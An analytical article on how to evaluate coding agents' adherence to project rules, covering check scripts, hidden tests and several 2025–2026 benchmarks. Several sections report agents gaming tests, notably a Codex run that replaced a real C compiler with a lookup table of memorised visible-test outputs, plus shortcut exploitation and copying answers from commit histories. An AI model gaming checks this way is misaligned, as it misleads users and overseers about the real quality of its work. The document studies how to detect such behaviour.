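An evaluator has to decide in advance what a check returns when it finds nothing. Su and colleagues told their models to answer "not compliant" if no snippet showed any trace of the decision, but most of the scripts that Voria and colleagues accepted returned a pass in that case. Missing evidence therefore lowers the score under the first default and raises it under the second. The second default produces vacuous passes. The term comes from logic, where "if this change contains an export, the change logs it" is vacuously true of every change without an export.

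The remedy is to separate a rule's condition from its requirement. Each of Dang and colleagues' checks first selects its targets, which may be the commits an agent made, the files it changed or the commands it ran. It then labels each target satisfied, violated or undetermined. If the check selects no targets, the rule doesn't apply and is left out of the score. "Undetermined" means that the rule applies but the available material isn't enough to tell whether the target complies.

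Voria and colleagues had not built this separation into their scripts, so they added an applicability filter afterwards. Each accepted script had been tested on invented example commits, and the filter runs the script only on real commits that touch a file type found in those examples. Instructions that concern only commit messages or branch names apply to every commit. The researchers first considered one rule per category, such as "testing instructions apply to test files", but a single category covered Python tests, Go tests and configuration files. The filter is still coarse, because an instruction about database code in Python counts as applicable to any commit that touches a Python file, so the script can still return an empty pass.

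Whether a decision applies also depends on its status. Su and colleagues counted decisions marked "proposed" or "WIP" (work in progress) as accepted, so their models could flag a violation of something the team had not yet agreed to.

For some rules, the right result is no finished work. *RepoComplianceBench*, the benchmark in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), draws on 455 rules from 102 open-source communities. Some of these communities ban AI-generated contributions, and others require a person to take over critical steps. Without help, every agent tested had a compliance rate of 0% on both kinds of rule. An evaluation that examines only finished patches cannot record a correct refusal. For these rules, a check should count an empty result as a pass rather than as "not applicable".

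When rules that don't apply are excluded from the score, an agent can avoid breaking rules by doing less work. For example, an agent that writes no documentation can't break the documentation rules. The score should therefore be reported with a test of whether the agent did the task and a count of the checks that applied. Dang and colleagues publish both. About a quarter of a project's rules applied in a typical run. When agents had to find the rules themselves, the model with the highest compliance also triggered the most rules and solved the most tasks, so its lead did not come from doing less work.

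### Writing the check and testing it

Both teams had language models write their scripts and tested the scripts on invented work before using them on real work. Dang and colleagues started with 1,759 rules and kept the 823 that were mandatory, within an agent's control and open to inspection. A model turned these into scripts averaging 43 lines. Each script had to correctly handle a case that satisfied the rule, one that violated it and one to which it did not apply.

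Voria and colleagues relied more on agreement between scripts. For each instruction, a model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of example commits, one compliant and one not, and the researchers ran every script on every pair. They accepted a script if it handled at least two pairs correctly and at least one other script agreed with it on enough pairs. They had planned to require exact agreement, but almost nothing met that standard in a pilot. Of the 2,429 instructions left without an accepted script, 57% failed because no script was correct often enough, and 41% because no second script agreed with the best one.

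Agreement between scripts is weak evidence when one model wrote all of them, and the tests, from the same description. If the model mistakes an example for a requirement, the same error can appear in both the script and its tests, and the script passes. At the error rate in the researchers' own spot check, about 1,200 of the 4,123 accepted scripts would test something other than the instruction. The example commits also lacked the third case that Dang and colleagues used, an example with nothing relevant in it. That case would have caught many of the scripts that return a pass when there is nothing to check.

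Two engineers reviewed 150 scripts for Dang and colleagues and accepted 87.2% of them, compared with the 71.3% that Voria and colleagues judged correct in their spot check. The difference doesn't measure the value of the third test case, because the teams also used different reviewers and models of very different strength. Both figures are good reasons to read generated checks before trusting them, starting with the most important ones.

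### Trying to pass it with bad work

Tests of this kind show whether a check can tell ordinary compliance from ordinary violations, but not how it handles work that looks compliant and defeats the decision's purpose. The evaluator should therefore produce some work like that, for example by asking for the laziest or most damaging change that would still pass.

The table applies this to the export button with three hypothetical checks. The first searches the code for `withAuditLog`. The second runs one export and looks for a new entry in the audit log. The third exports data as two users, through every available route, and compares the user, data and time in each entry with what happened.

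| Work submitted | Serves the purpose? | Name search | One export | Two users, every route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions `withAuditLog` only in a comment | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Uses the function but records every export under the name "system" | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Logs downloads from the button but not from the API | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Logs small exports correctly and loses the entries for very large ones | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |
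| Uses an older service that already logs each job correctly | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The name search is wrong in all five rows. Each stronger check came from looking at work the previous check got wrong, and all three checks get the fourth row wrong. The evaluator can add a very large export to the test, or decide that such exports are too rare to matter and record them as a known gap. The examples are worth keeping either way, so that anyone who later simplifies the check can see what the simpler version lets through.

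Stronger checks take more work. The third one needs a running application, two accounts and a list of export routes, and it works for only one kind of task, while a script that measures the first line of a commit message works for every commit in the project. It seems sensible to accept a pattern search where a false pass does little harm, and to build a test of behaviour where the decision protects something important. A model judge is another option for decisions that no script can settle, but it should be tested with the same attempts to fool it.

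### What the compliance rates show

After these losses, Voria and colleagues had 18,594 instruction-commit pairs. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but the median was 100%. The average hides the split between instructions that agents always followed and those they never did.

Part of this split comes from small numbers, since 26.3% of the instructions had only one applicable commit. Among instructions with at least five applicable commits, the share at the two extremes was still 86.2%, compared with 91.7% overall.

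That check does not account for faulty scripts. A script that requires a file name the instruction gave only as an example will fail nearly every commit, and one that passes whenever it finds nothing may pass nearly every commit. Checking more commits doesn't help, because the script repeats its mistake on each one. Both faults push scores towards 0% or 100%, so agents may have followed some of the instructions in the "never followed" group. If an instruction scores zero, the team should read the script before rewriting the instruction.

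Most differences between categories were fragile. Instructions about implementation details had an average rate of 63.6%, compared with 49.2% for those about testing, and this gap held up when the researchers required more commits per instruction. Instructions about the development process, such as how to name branches, averaged 34.0%, but with that requirement there was too little evidence to support the gap.

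In the study's comparison of agents, GitHub Copilot's commits followed the average instruction 66.0% of the time, against 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for OpenAI Codex. In the stricter analysis, Copilot's lead held up over Claude Code but not over Codex. Neither result ranks the agents fairly, because each worked in different projects with different instructions.

The rates have two other limits. The scripts checked whole files before and after each commit, without a list of the changed lines, so an old violation could count against an agent that had only edited another part of the file. Also, nobody observed what the agents would have done without the instructions. An agent that names its methods in the usual style for the language will comply with an instruction to do so even if it never reads the instruction file. The rates therefore measure how well the work matches the instruction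 file, and a high rate doesn't show that the instruction file had any effect.

Faulty scripts push the average in both directions, as Voria and colleagues admit in their limitations section, so they go too far when they call the reported non-compliance a floor in their discussion.

### The 46% and 95% benchmark

Dillon and Varanasi built their benchmark to measure how much it helps to give a coding agent a team's recorded decisions. They wrote a small analytics application, invented 15 product decisions for it and chose eight tasks, such as the export button. Each task involves two or three decisions that an agent is likely to miss. Each of these is worth 1 to 3 points, for a total of 41 across all tasks. They used regular expressions (text search patterns) to check the agent's code changes for right and wrong solutions. Claude Code scored 19 points (46%) with access to the codebase alone.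 With Brief, a system that retrieves a team's decisions and customer information, it scored 39 (95%). Dillon and Varanasi ran each task three times under each condition and reported averages.

Dillon and Varanasi work for Brief, the company that makes the product, so their design deserves a close look, and they are open about several of its weaknesses. They chose decisions that were hidden or misleading in the code, and they scored the agent on the same decisions that Brief retrieves, which they call partly circular. The 46% measures how many decisions an agent can work out from the code. It is hardly an adherence score in the usual sense, because nobody gave that agent the decisions.

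Besides information, the two arms also differed in workflow, time limit and model use. With Brief, the agent first wrote a specification with acceptance criteria and could ask for advice while it worked. It had 30 minutes per task, while the baseline had five. The baseline averaged about 5.1 minutes, so the limit may have cut some runs short. *46% to 95%*, a post about the results on Brief's company blog, adds that the arm with Brief used Claude Opus 4.6 more heavily, though both arms reportedly used that model for planning.

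The post argues that information was the main cause, because both arms scored 100% on two tasks whose decisions were visible in the code. But those tasks could not have shown a benefit from a better workflow, since the baseline had no room to improve. Other results in the paper suggest that the workflow or the extra time contributed. The text says the baseline followed 100% of the decisions visible in the code, but the paper's table lists eight such decisions, and the baseline missed three of them at least once. With Brief, the agent followed all eight.

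The scores contain other inconsistencies. One table shows the Brief arm following every decision on every task, yet Brief lost a point on each of two tasks. The paper attributes one lost point to partial credit for a non-standard event name in the audit log, although it describes the scoring as pass or fail. It calls this Brief's only shortfall and doesn't explain the other lost point. The baseline, by contrast, got no credit for partly meeting a decision about API routes. The paper also reports 838 tests written with Brief, including 112 in a change of only 275 lines, so the figure may well count lines of test code.

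A more serious problem is that some checks may not have applied. The audit-log decision, as worded in the paper, covers data exports, but the baseline lost three points for it on the task about deleting items. Another three points depended on a rule about environment variables (settings supplied to a program from outside), on a task where the baseline's solution apparently used none. Without these two checks, the score is 19 of 35 points (54%) for the baseline and 33 of 35 (94%) with Brief. Adding two points for the decision the baseline partly met, and two for one the authors marked "unclear", would raise the baseline's score to 66%. With all these corrections, Brief's advantage shrinks from 49 percentage points to about 29.

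A human reviewer who did not know which arm had produced each change agreed with the automatic scores to within 5%. The reviewer used the same pass and fail criteria as the script, so the agreement shows that the script's patterns matched what they were supposed to match, but not that the changes served the purposes of the decisions. The paper describes no test in which someone ran an export and read the audit log.

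The reviewer also judged whether each change was ready to merge, meaning it could be added to the project without rework. Two of the eight baseline changes were ready, compared with all eight made with Brief. This is better evidence because it covers the whole change, and the reviewer accepted both of the Brief changes that had lost points. It is still one person's opinion, formed after applying the scoring criteria. The blinding was probably imperfect, since the changes made with Brief included tests and the baseline changes did not. The authors ran 48 sessions but released only 16 pull requests (proposed changes), one per task and arm, so the judgement apparently covers a third of the runs.

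The benchmark is reasonable evidence that agents miss decisions that nobody shows them. It doesn't establish that a team needs this product, because it didn't include a test where the agent simply received the decisions in a file. Dang and colleagues came closer to that test. They first gave agents a link to a project's documentation, then put the extracted rules in a local file and told the agents to read it. Compliance rose by 8.75% on average. The two gains are not directly comparable, because these agents started with more information than the benchmark's baseline, and nobody had picked the rules for being easy to miss. But a team could paste its own decision log into the instruction file and rerun the checks in an afternoon.

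## Testing with checks the agent has not seen

If an agent can run the checks while it works, a high score may mean only that it fitted its work to those checks. An evaluator can test for this with held-out tests, which cover the same requirements but are never shown to the agent. Work that meets the requirements should pass both sets, while work that fits only the visible tests will tend to fail the hidden ones. Researchers on automatic program repair had named this problem before coding agents existed. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) credits Smith and colleagues with the term "overfitting patch" and Qi and colleagues with "plausible patches", code changes that pass every test and are still wrong.

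### Comparing two pass rates

The measure is a subtraction:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In the export example, suppose the evaluator writes 20 visible tests, each of which downloads one report from the dashboard and checks for an entry in the audit log. The evaluator also writes 40 hidden tests, which download reports through the API, with filters applied, or as two users at once. An agent passes 19 of the visible tests (95%) and 26 of the hidden ones (65%), a gap of 30 percentage points. If the tests failed independently, this gap would have a standard error of about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But one fault often breaks several tests, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The evaluator should also report both pass rates, because a program that doesn't run fails every test and has a gap of zero.

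*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured something similar on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports in open-source Python projects. A language model wrote a test from each bug report, while the project's own tests stayed hidden. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 code changes passed the model-written test, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. The model then revised the changes that had failed its own test. Another 22 passed, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests, which raised the overall failure rate to 25.5%.

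The revision may not be to blame, because the 22 were also the bugs the model had got wrong the first time and were probably harder. Ahmed and colleagues also did not separate weak code from weak model-written tests. The larger studies that followed have the same problem.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) applied the method to whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that mostly exercise one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. In the SQL database task, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test may need all three in one query.

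The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, which ran several models. Over about 2,000 runs, nearly all visible scores were close to the maximum, but hidden scores varied widely. Zhao and colleagues measured how program size affected the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. It grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. (The abstract gives 28 points and calls it simply "the gap".) The R² was only 0.21, so length explains about a fifth of the variation, and a team cannot predict its own gap from the size of its project. Some large tasks also have few hidden tests. The SQL task has 11, so each is worth about nine points.

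Each agent worked inside an outer loop that determined which version of the program to develop further. *Linear* revises a single version repeatedly and submits the last one. *Autoresearch* also revises a single line of versions but keeps the one with the best visible score. *AIDE* builds a tree of versions and extends the most promising branch. Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

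All four SpecBench authors work at the company Weco AI, and three of them co-wrote the paper that introduced AIDE. These ties are relevant to the comparison of AIDE with its rivals, although the results hardly favor AIDE.

More search did not close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and rose in later steps, and the worst gaps persisted throughout. Autoresearch's gap was flatter but stayed above zero. The paper plots only the difference between the visible and hidden scores, which can widen either because the hidden score falls or because both scores rise and the visible one rises faster. Extra steps have made the work worse only if the hidden score fell, so an evaluator should plot both scores.

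In one run, the task was to write a C compiler, a tool that turns source code into a working program. Codex ran the visible test programs through the compiler already installed on the machine and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE discarded it for the lookup table, which scored higher on the visible tests.

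### What the gap proves and what it leaves open

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. They argue that the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification, so a program that met the specification would pass them. If that premise holds, a failed hidden test proves that the program does not meet the specification and that the visible score overstated its quality. Users of the program need to know that whatever the cause, but the premise doesn't establish why the program fell short.

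A lack of ability would produce the same pattern. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so the hidden suite is harder to pass. Suppose an agent builds every feature correctly on its own, and each interaction between features works nine times in ten. A hidden test that depends on five such interactions will pass only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), which gives a gap of 41 points without any gaming. SpecBench found that weaker models have larger gaps, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits gaming. So does the gap's growth with program size, since larger programs have more interactions to get wrong.

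Zhao and colleagues found evidence for this reading when they inspected the programs. Deliberate exploits were rare. The most common failure was what they call feature isolation, in which an agent wrote separate code for each SQL feature, with no shared record of tables and columns, and the parts failed when a query combined them. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. They say this was not deliberate.

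Zhao and colleagues also added combined-feature tests to the visible suite. The gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do that work once the visible tests checked for it. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The researchers suggest that some combinations are hard to implement.

Their most telling comparison involves Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Nobody had optimised it against SpecBench's visible tests, yet it passed 97.8% of them and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Most of its failures were on tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. Its developers had worked towards a well-known suite of valid programs, so they had never tested for this. Zhao and colleagues count the result as reward hacking under human guidance,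 but it looks more like an oversight in the developers' choice of tests.

Even the 14.5 points are hard to interpret, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the suite the developers had used. If the compiler passed all of those, as its record suggests, it passed only about 66% of the other 149. Whether a test is hidden depends on the work being tested and who made it.

A small positive gap is normal even without a harder exam. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents prediction tasks in which the public test data contained a planted shortcut. In one task, the same entities (users or devices, for example) appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up values it was supposed to predict. The hidden data had new entities, and the shortcut no longer worked. In the two tasks scored by prediction error, runs that model judges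 labelled as hacking had a median gap of 1.005, compared with 0.012 for the rest. But 72.4% of the runs in the second group were also slightly worse on the hidden data. The size of the gap separated the groups, and its sign was nearly useless. (The judges saw the hidden scores, so this does not independently confirm their labels.)

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad and colleagues removed one specific shortcut and kept the task otherwise similar, so a large gap points to a known cause. SpecBench also changes the difficulty, so the cause of a gap is less clear. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to cheat in training, states the general rule that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". Its researchers looked for evidence in the code itself, such as values copied from the visible tests. To establish how much a shortcut raised a score,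 an evaluator needs a comparison on the same task without the shortcut. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) build this comparison into their definition of score inflation in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*

A gap of zero does not prove that the aim was served either, because both suites can miss the same fault, such as an agent logging every export under the name "system".

### Why EvilGenie found hidden tests less useful

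Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld reached a less favourable view of hidden tests in *EvilGenie* (November 2025, revised May 2026). They gave three commercial agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, in a folder where the agent could read and edit most of the tests. They held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and compared the results with human review and model judges that read the submitted code.

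Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. On review, seven were reward hacking, and three were heuristics that worked for many inputs without solving the problem. The other four were genuine attempts, of which three ran too slowly and one missed an edge case. Five of the seven hacks came from nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The other 145 problems accounted for nine of the fourteen submissions, and two of those nine were hacks.

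Hidden tests also missed some bad work, as three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every visible and hidden test. GPT-5, used as a judge, did better on the well-specified problems. It wrongly flagged one legitimate solution and missed no known hack. That result is based on only 12 examples of hacking. The reviewers examined the flagged submissions but only spot-checked the others, so they may have overlooked a hack that every method missed.

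The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because their hidden tests measure different things.

| | SpecBench | EvilGenie |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Mainly combinations of features that the visible tests cover separately | A random sample of the same tests |
| Memorised answers | Fail | Usually fail |
| A shortcut that suits typical inputs | Often fails | May pass |
| Sound parts that don't work together | Fail | Seldom arise in such short programs |
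| Size of the work | Reference solutions of 1,500 to 110,000 lines | One solution file per problem |
| What counts as hacking | Any positive gap | What a human reviewer confirms |

A random sample of tests has the same gaps as the full set. If most of a problem's tests have the answer zero, a program that returns zero for large inputs will do well on both the visible and the hidden tests. EvilGenie's programs are also short enough for a judge to read in full, which is much harder with a 50,000-line compiler. Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which judges did substantially worse on larger code bases. They still recommend hidden tests as a first filter to reduce the number of calls to a judge. Both studies found outright cheating uncommon when the task was clear.

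### How different the hidden tests should be

The comparison suggests using hidden tests at several distances from the visible ones and reporting a pass rate for each distance. Suppose a visible test downloads the March report as one user. The nearest hidden test downloads the April report as another user. A more distant one downloads the same report through the API, and the most distant has two users export filtered reports at the same time. An agent that fails the nearest tests has probably fitted its work to particular values. If it fails only the most distant ones, the evaluator has found a real defect but has little reason to suspect the agent of gaming the tests.

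*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for adding tests that an existing suite lacks. It first identifies code that a change affects but no test exercises, and generates tests for that code. A model then writes plausible but wrong changes, and the method adds tests to reject any that still pass. The new tests are meant not to depend on details of the reference solution, so that other correct solutions can pass. About 20% of the previously accepted changes from the top 30 entries on a SWE-bench leaderboard failed the stronger tests.

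### Keeping new requirements out

The gap is uninformative if the hidden tests require something the agent could not have known. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a task from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, in which the instructions showed one space at the start of a line but the hidden tests required two. An agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken, some for reasons like this and others because their tests were too weak.

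Such faults are common when evaluators take hidden tests from an existing project, because programmers write those tests to confirm one particular solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a task whose description covered one bug, while its tests came from a change that fixed three.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) suggest screening tests by asking whether every correct solution that competent developers might reasonably write would pass. These developers know the project and have read the specification, but have not seen the tests or the original solution. In one Django task, according to the bug report, a date field should not crash when someone submits a huge number. The hidden test passes only if the code returns the exact text "0-0-0". A developer who returned the submitted values instead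 would stop the crash but fail the test.

They put this question to two language models and counted a task as overspecified only if both agreed. The models flagged 89% of the tasks that human auditors had found overspecified and 4% of those known to be fine, although both sets contained mostly clear cases. The models also flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that experts had already screened for this fault, and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

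Loosening the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified let 61% of 2,186 failed solutions pass. That is an upper bound on the share that were correct, since a looser test is also easier for wrong solutions to pass. When Aggarwal and Hu applied the same loosening to tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of failed solutions passed. Five tasks accounted for most of these passes, and in four of them the solutions they inspected missed a related case of the bug.

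A team writing its own hidden tests can apply the question to each one:

1. Find the words in the recorded decision, or the established practice in the project, that the test enforces.
2. If there are none, describe a reasonable solution that would fail.
3. If such a solution exists, loosen the test or add the missing detail to the decision.
4. Confirm that a known good solution still passes and that several known bad ones still fail.

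The last step needs more than one bad example. Aggarwal and Hu required each loosened test to fail on the unrepaired code, but one of their tests met that requirement and still accepted an obviously wrong file path.

This screening will sometimes exclude a test that matters, such as one for the user name, which the audit-log decision leaves out. The evaluator should keep that test but report it separately. Failing it reveals an omission in the written decision, so counting the failure in the gap would blame the agent for following the decision as written.

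### Leaks and replacement

Hidden tests lose their value once information about them reaches the agent or its developers. The simplest leak is a test file the agent can open, which Gabor and colleagues prevented by writing the hidden tests to disk only after the agent had finished. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measures this risk by planting solutions and tests where an agent could find them and recording whether it opens them. Any access it records is real, but agents can cheat in other ways, so the measured rate is a lower bound on cheating. Commit histories can also leak answers. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

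Training data is harder to control. OpenAI probed three models from different companies for knowledge of SWE-bench Verified, and each could reproduce the original solution or specific wording from the description for some tasks. Earlier, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included details of it from Django's release notes. Getting an unstated detail right is therefore a useful sign that test material has leaked into the training data. OpenAI recommends writing tests privately, protecting published ones with passwords, and adding canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers find and remove test material from training data.

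Scores leak information even when the tests stay secret. If a developer submits many versions and keeps the one with the best hidden score, that score will tend to overstate the version's true pass rate. With 40 hidden tests, the best of 20 equally good versions, each with a true pass rate of 65%, will score about 79% on average. Shao and colleagues mention agents that reconstructed hidden targets from the feedback they received. Less detailed feedback may not help much. When Ahmed and colleagues told Claude only whether its code passed a test, 8 of the 14 revised solutions that passed still failed the project's tests, compared with 14 of 22 when Claude could see the test.

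Because no fixed number of uses makes a hidden suite stale, the evaluator can check for staleness by keeping a small reserve of tests that nobody has used for any decision and occasionally running it alongside the regular hidden suite. If the agent does clearly better on the regular suite than on a reserve of similar difficulty, the regular suite needs replacing. Individual tests need replacing sooner. Once a developer has read a failing hidden test and fixed the agent or its instructions in response, that test belongs in the visible suite, and the evaluator needs a new hidden test for the same requirement.

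## Testing with instructions that leave requirements out

Hidden tests that stay within the written requirements can't catch an agent that does exactly what someone wrote and still misses the aim. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The agent adds a working one, and customers start paying twice. The shop's request logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, and only the response got lost. The owner needs the shop to charge each order exactly once, but doesn't know that retries put this at risk.

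This work would pass an adherence check for "add a retry module" but fail a check for double charges. Liu and colleagues consider the second check fair, even though nobody warned the agent, because it could have read the logs in the project. They use the term *outcome alignment* for the ability to treat an instruction as evidence of what the task requires, combine it with evidence from the project, and deliver work that meets the unstated requirements.

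### Two instructions for the same task

To test this, the evaluator first lists the requirements that the finished work has to meet, writes a check for each, and leaves them unchanged from then on. These are the *true requirements*. The evaluator then confirms that an agent could discover each one from the code, the records or an experiment it is able to run. One run gets an instruction that contains all the requirements. Another gets only what a plausible owner would have known. The project, tools and checks stay the same, so

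cost of the omission = success with the full instruction − success with the partial instruction

An agent that succeeds with the full instruction can evidently do the work. Its result with the incomplete instruction is therefore easier to interpret than a gap between visible and hidden tests, which can simply reflect a lack of ability.

TiGanEval, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, contains 64 such tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five true requirements. The partial instructions state or imply 46 of the 320 requirements, or 14%, with none in 25 tasks, one in 32 tasks and two in the other seven. Some owners also have a mistaken theory. For example, one proposes splitting database queries at every comma, although quoted values can contain commas.

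The agents worked under three conditions. In the *full* condition, an agent received the complete instruction and could submit once. In the *partial* condition, it received the partial instruction and could submit up to four times. In the *literal* condition, it also received the partial instruction, along with a system prompt containing directions to treat the owner's explicit requests as the complete specification and leave other defects alone, even if fixing them would improve the project.

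After a failed submission, a language model playing the owner described one consequence, such as an order charged twice, without stating the rule behind it. Liu and colleagues report a score (the share of the five requirements met) and a success rate (the share of tasks in which the agent met all five).

### How much the models lost

The table gives success rates for five of the eight frontier models tested.

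| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, by the fourth | Full, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |

All eight scored 53 to 67 points lower on success with the partial instruction than with the full one. Four small open models failed most tasks even with the full instruction, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of missing requirements.

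The score falls by less than the success rate does, 23 to 43 points, because success requires meeting every requirement. An agent with an independent 69% chance of meeting each of five requirements has only a 16% chance of meeting them all. MiMo-v2.6-Pro met 69% of the requirements on its first partial submission, although the instructions covered only 14% of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that outcome alignment is "broadly missing". That seems too harsh for the better models, although some of the 69% may be ordinary good practice, since even agents with the literal prompt met 26% to 50% of the requirements.

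Treating the instruction as evidence raised the first score by 16 to 34 points over literal execution, and the fourth by 7 to 24. A team shouldn't expect that much from adding a similar sentence to its own prompt, because the literal prompt forbids inferences that an agent might make without being told to, and none of the conditions used an ordinary prompt.

Omitted requirements were harder to infer on research tasks than on software tasks. The frontier models' first partial scores were 30% to 66% of their full scores on research tasks, compared with 56% to 81% on software tasks. Running the program often reveals a missed software requirement, but a missed research requirement, such as a control that an experiment needs, causes no error, so the agent has to notice it in the records.

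### Feedback and planning

Allowing four submissions raised success rates a lot, but every frontier model still scored 16 to 47 points lower than it had with the full instruction and a single submission. The test's design explains part of this gap. The owner reports one problem after each failed submission, so an agent learns of at most three problems before its last attempt, and 57 of the 64 tasks leave at least four requirements unstated.

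The agents also made poor use of the reports they received. They fixed 45% of the reported requirements by the next submission and another 15% by the one after. They had still not fixed the other 40% by then, although the same models met 84% of those requirements when they had the full instruction. A report describes a symptom, and the agent has to work out the rule. In one task, the owner reports that a connection stayed open after a response ended. An agent that repairs only that case still fails, because the rule requires the program to close the connection exactly once, whether the transfer finishes, fails or is abandoned by the caller.

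Models differed widely on the same task. One owner wanted a nightly check for unplanned configuration changes. GPT-5.6-Luna met one of the five requirements at first, then three, four and finally all five, including one that no message had mentioned. GPT-5.6-Sol met two at first and never met more, and it resubmitted unchanged work twice. With the literal prompt, Luna met none. It failed even the requirement the owner had stated, because the details were in a project file.

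Liu and colleagues also tested three models in a plan mode, in which the agent first investigated without being able to edit anything, then wrote a plan and carried it out. The success rate fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and stayed at 3.1% for Luna. Luna's score rose from 41.6% to 45.9%, but its average over three repeats without plan mode was 44.7%, so the rise is probably noise. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then implemented an incomplete plan. Nobody reviewed the plans, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from showing them to the owner first.

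### Why the runs failed

The researchers audited 100 failed runs from the partial condition and gave each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent used a rule of its own in place of one the project documents | 25 |
| The agent replayed a record, the output contained the violation, and it never fixed the problem | 21 |
| The agent repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
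| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the experiment that would have settled the question | 5 |
| A repair broke a requirement that the work had already met | 4 |
| The run collapsed, for example into repeated identical calls | 24 |

In the first five rows (72 runs), the agent mishandled evidence available to it. Only the 10 runs in which it followed a mistaken owner are clear cases of too much obedience. In the largest group, the agent went beyond the text and got it wrong, and a general instruction to infer more could make that group larger.

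### How often real instructions fall short

Liu and colleagues also looked at 100 real sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful follow-up requirements in those sessions before the user stated them. They could see the whole conversation and counted errors that appeared during the work as evidence, so the figure is probably higher than the share an agent could have inferred at the start.

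These sessions are better evidence than the 53-to-67-point loss that the problem is common, because the procedure for building TiGanEval's tasks selects for a large loss. Language-model agents built the tasks from existing, fully specified ones, and human experts then reviewed and repaired them. The building agent first wrote a complete solution and then deleted whatever in the project stated the design. It also had to confirm that a literal solution would fail a set number of requirements, while another agent checked that the two instructions produced different results. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often a team's own instructions will fail.

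Real projects could be easier than TiGanEval if somebody has documented the rule, or harder if the rule has left no trace. TiGanEval excludes untraceable rules by design, since every requirement must be discoverable and the evidence must point to one correct behaviour.

The simulated owner is also more orderly than most users. It reports one real problem at a time, while people may complain about several things at once, describe them badly or change their minds. When the researchers regenerated 150 of its messages, 96% contained only what the owner could have observed, so the simulator is consistent but not necessarily realistic.

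### The case against acting on inferred aims

An agent that follows instructions literally is at least predictable, while one that acts on an inferred aim may guess wrongly, do more than anyone authorised, or undo a deliberate decision. Suppose the team in the export example had promised its staff to keep user names out of the audit log but hadn't recorded the promise anywhere in the project. An agent that reasoned from the usual purpose of an audit log would add the names, because it couldn't tell from the code alone that they had been left out on purpose.

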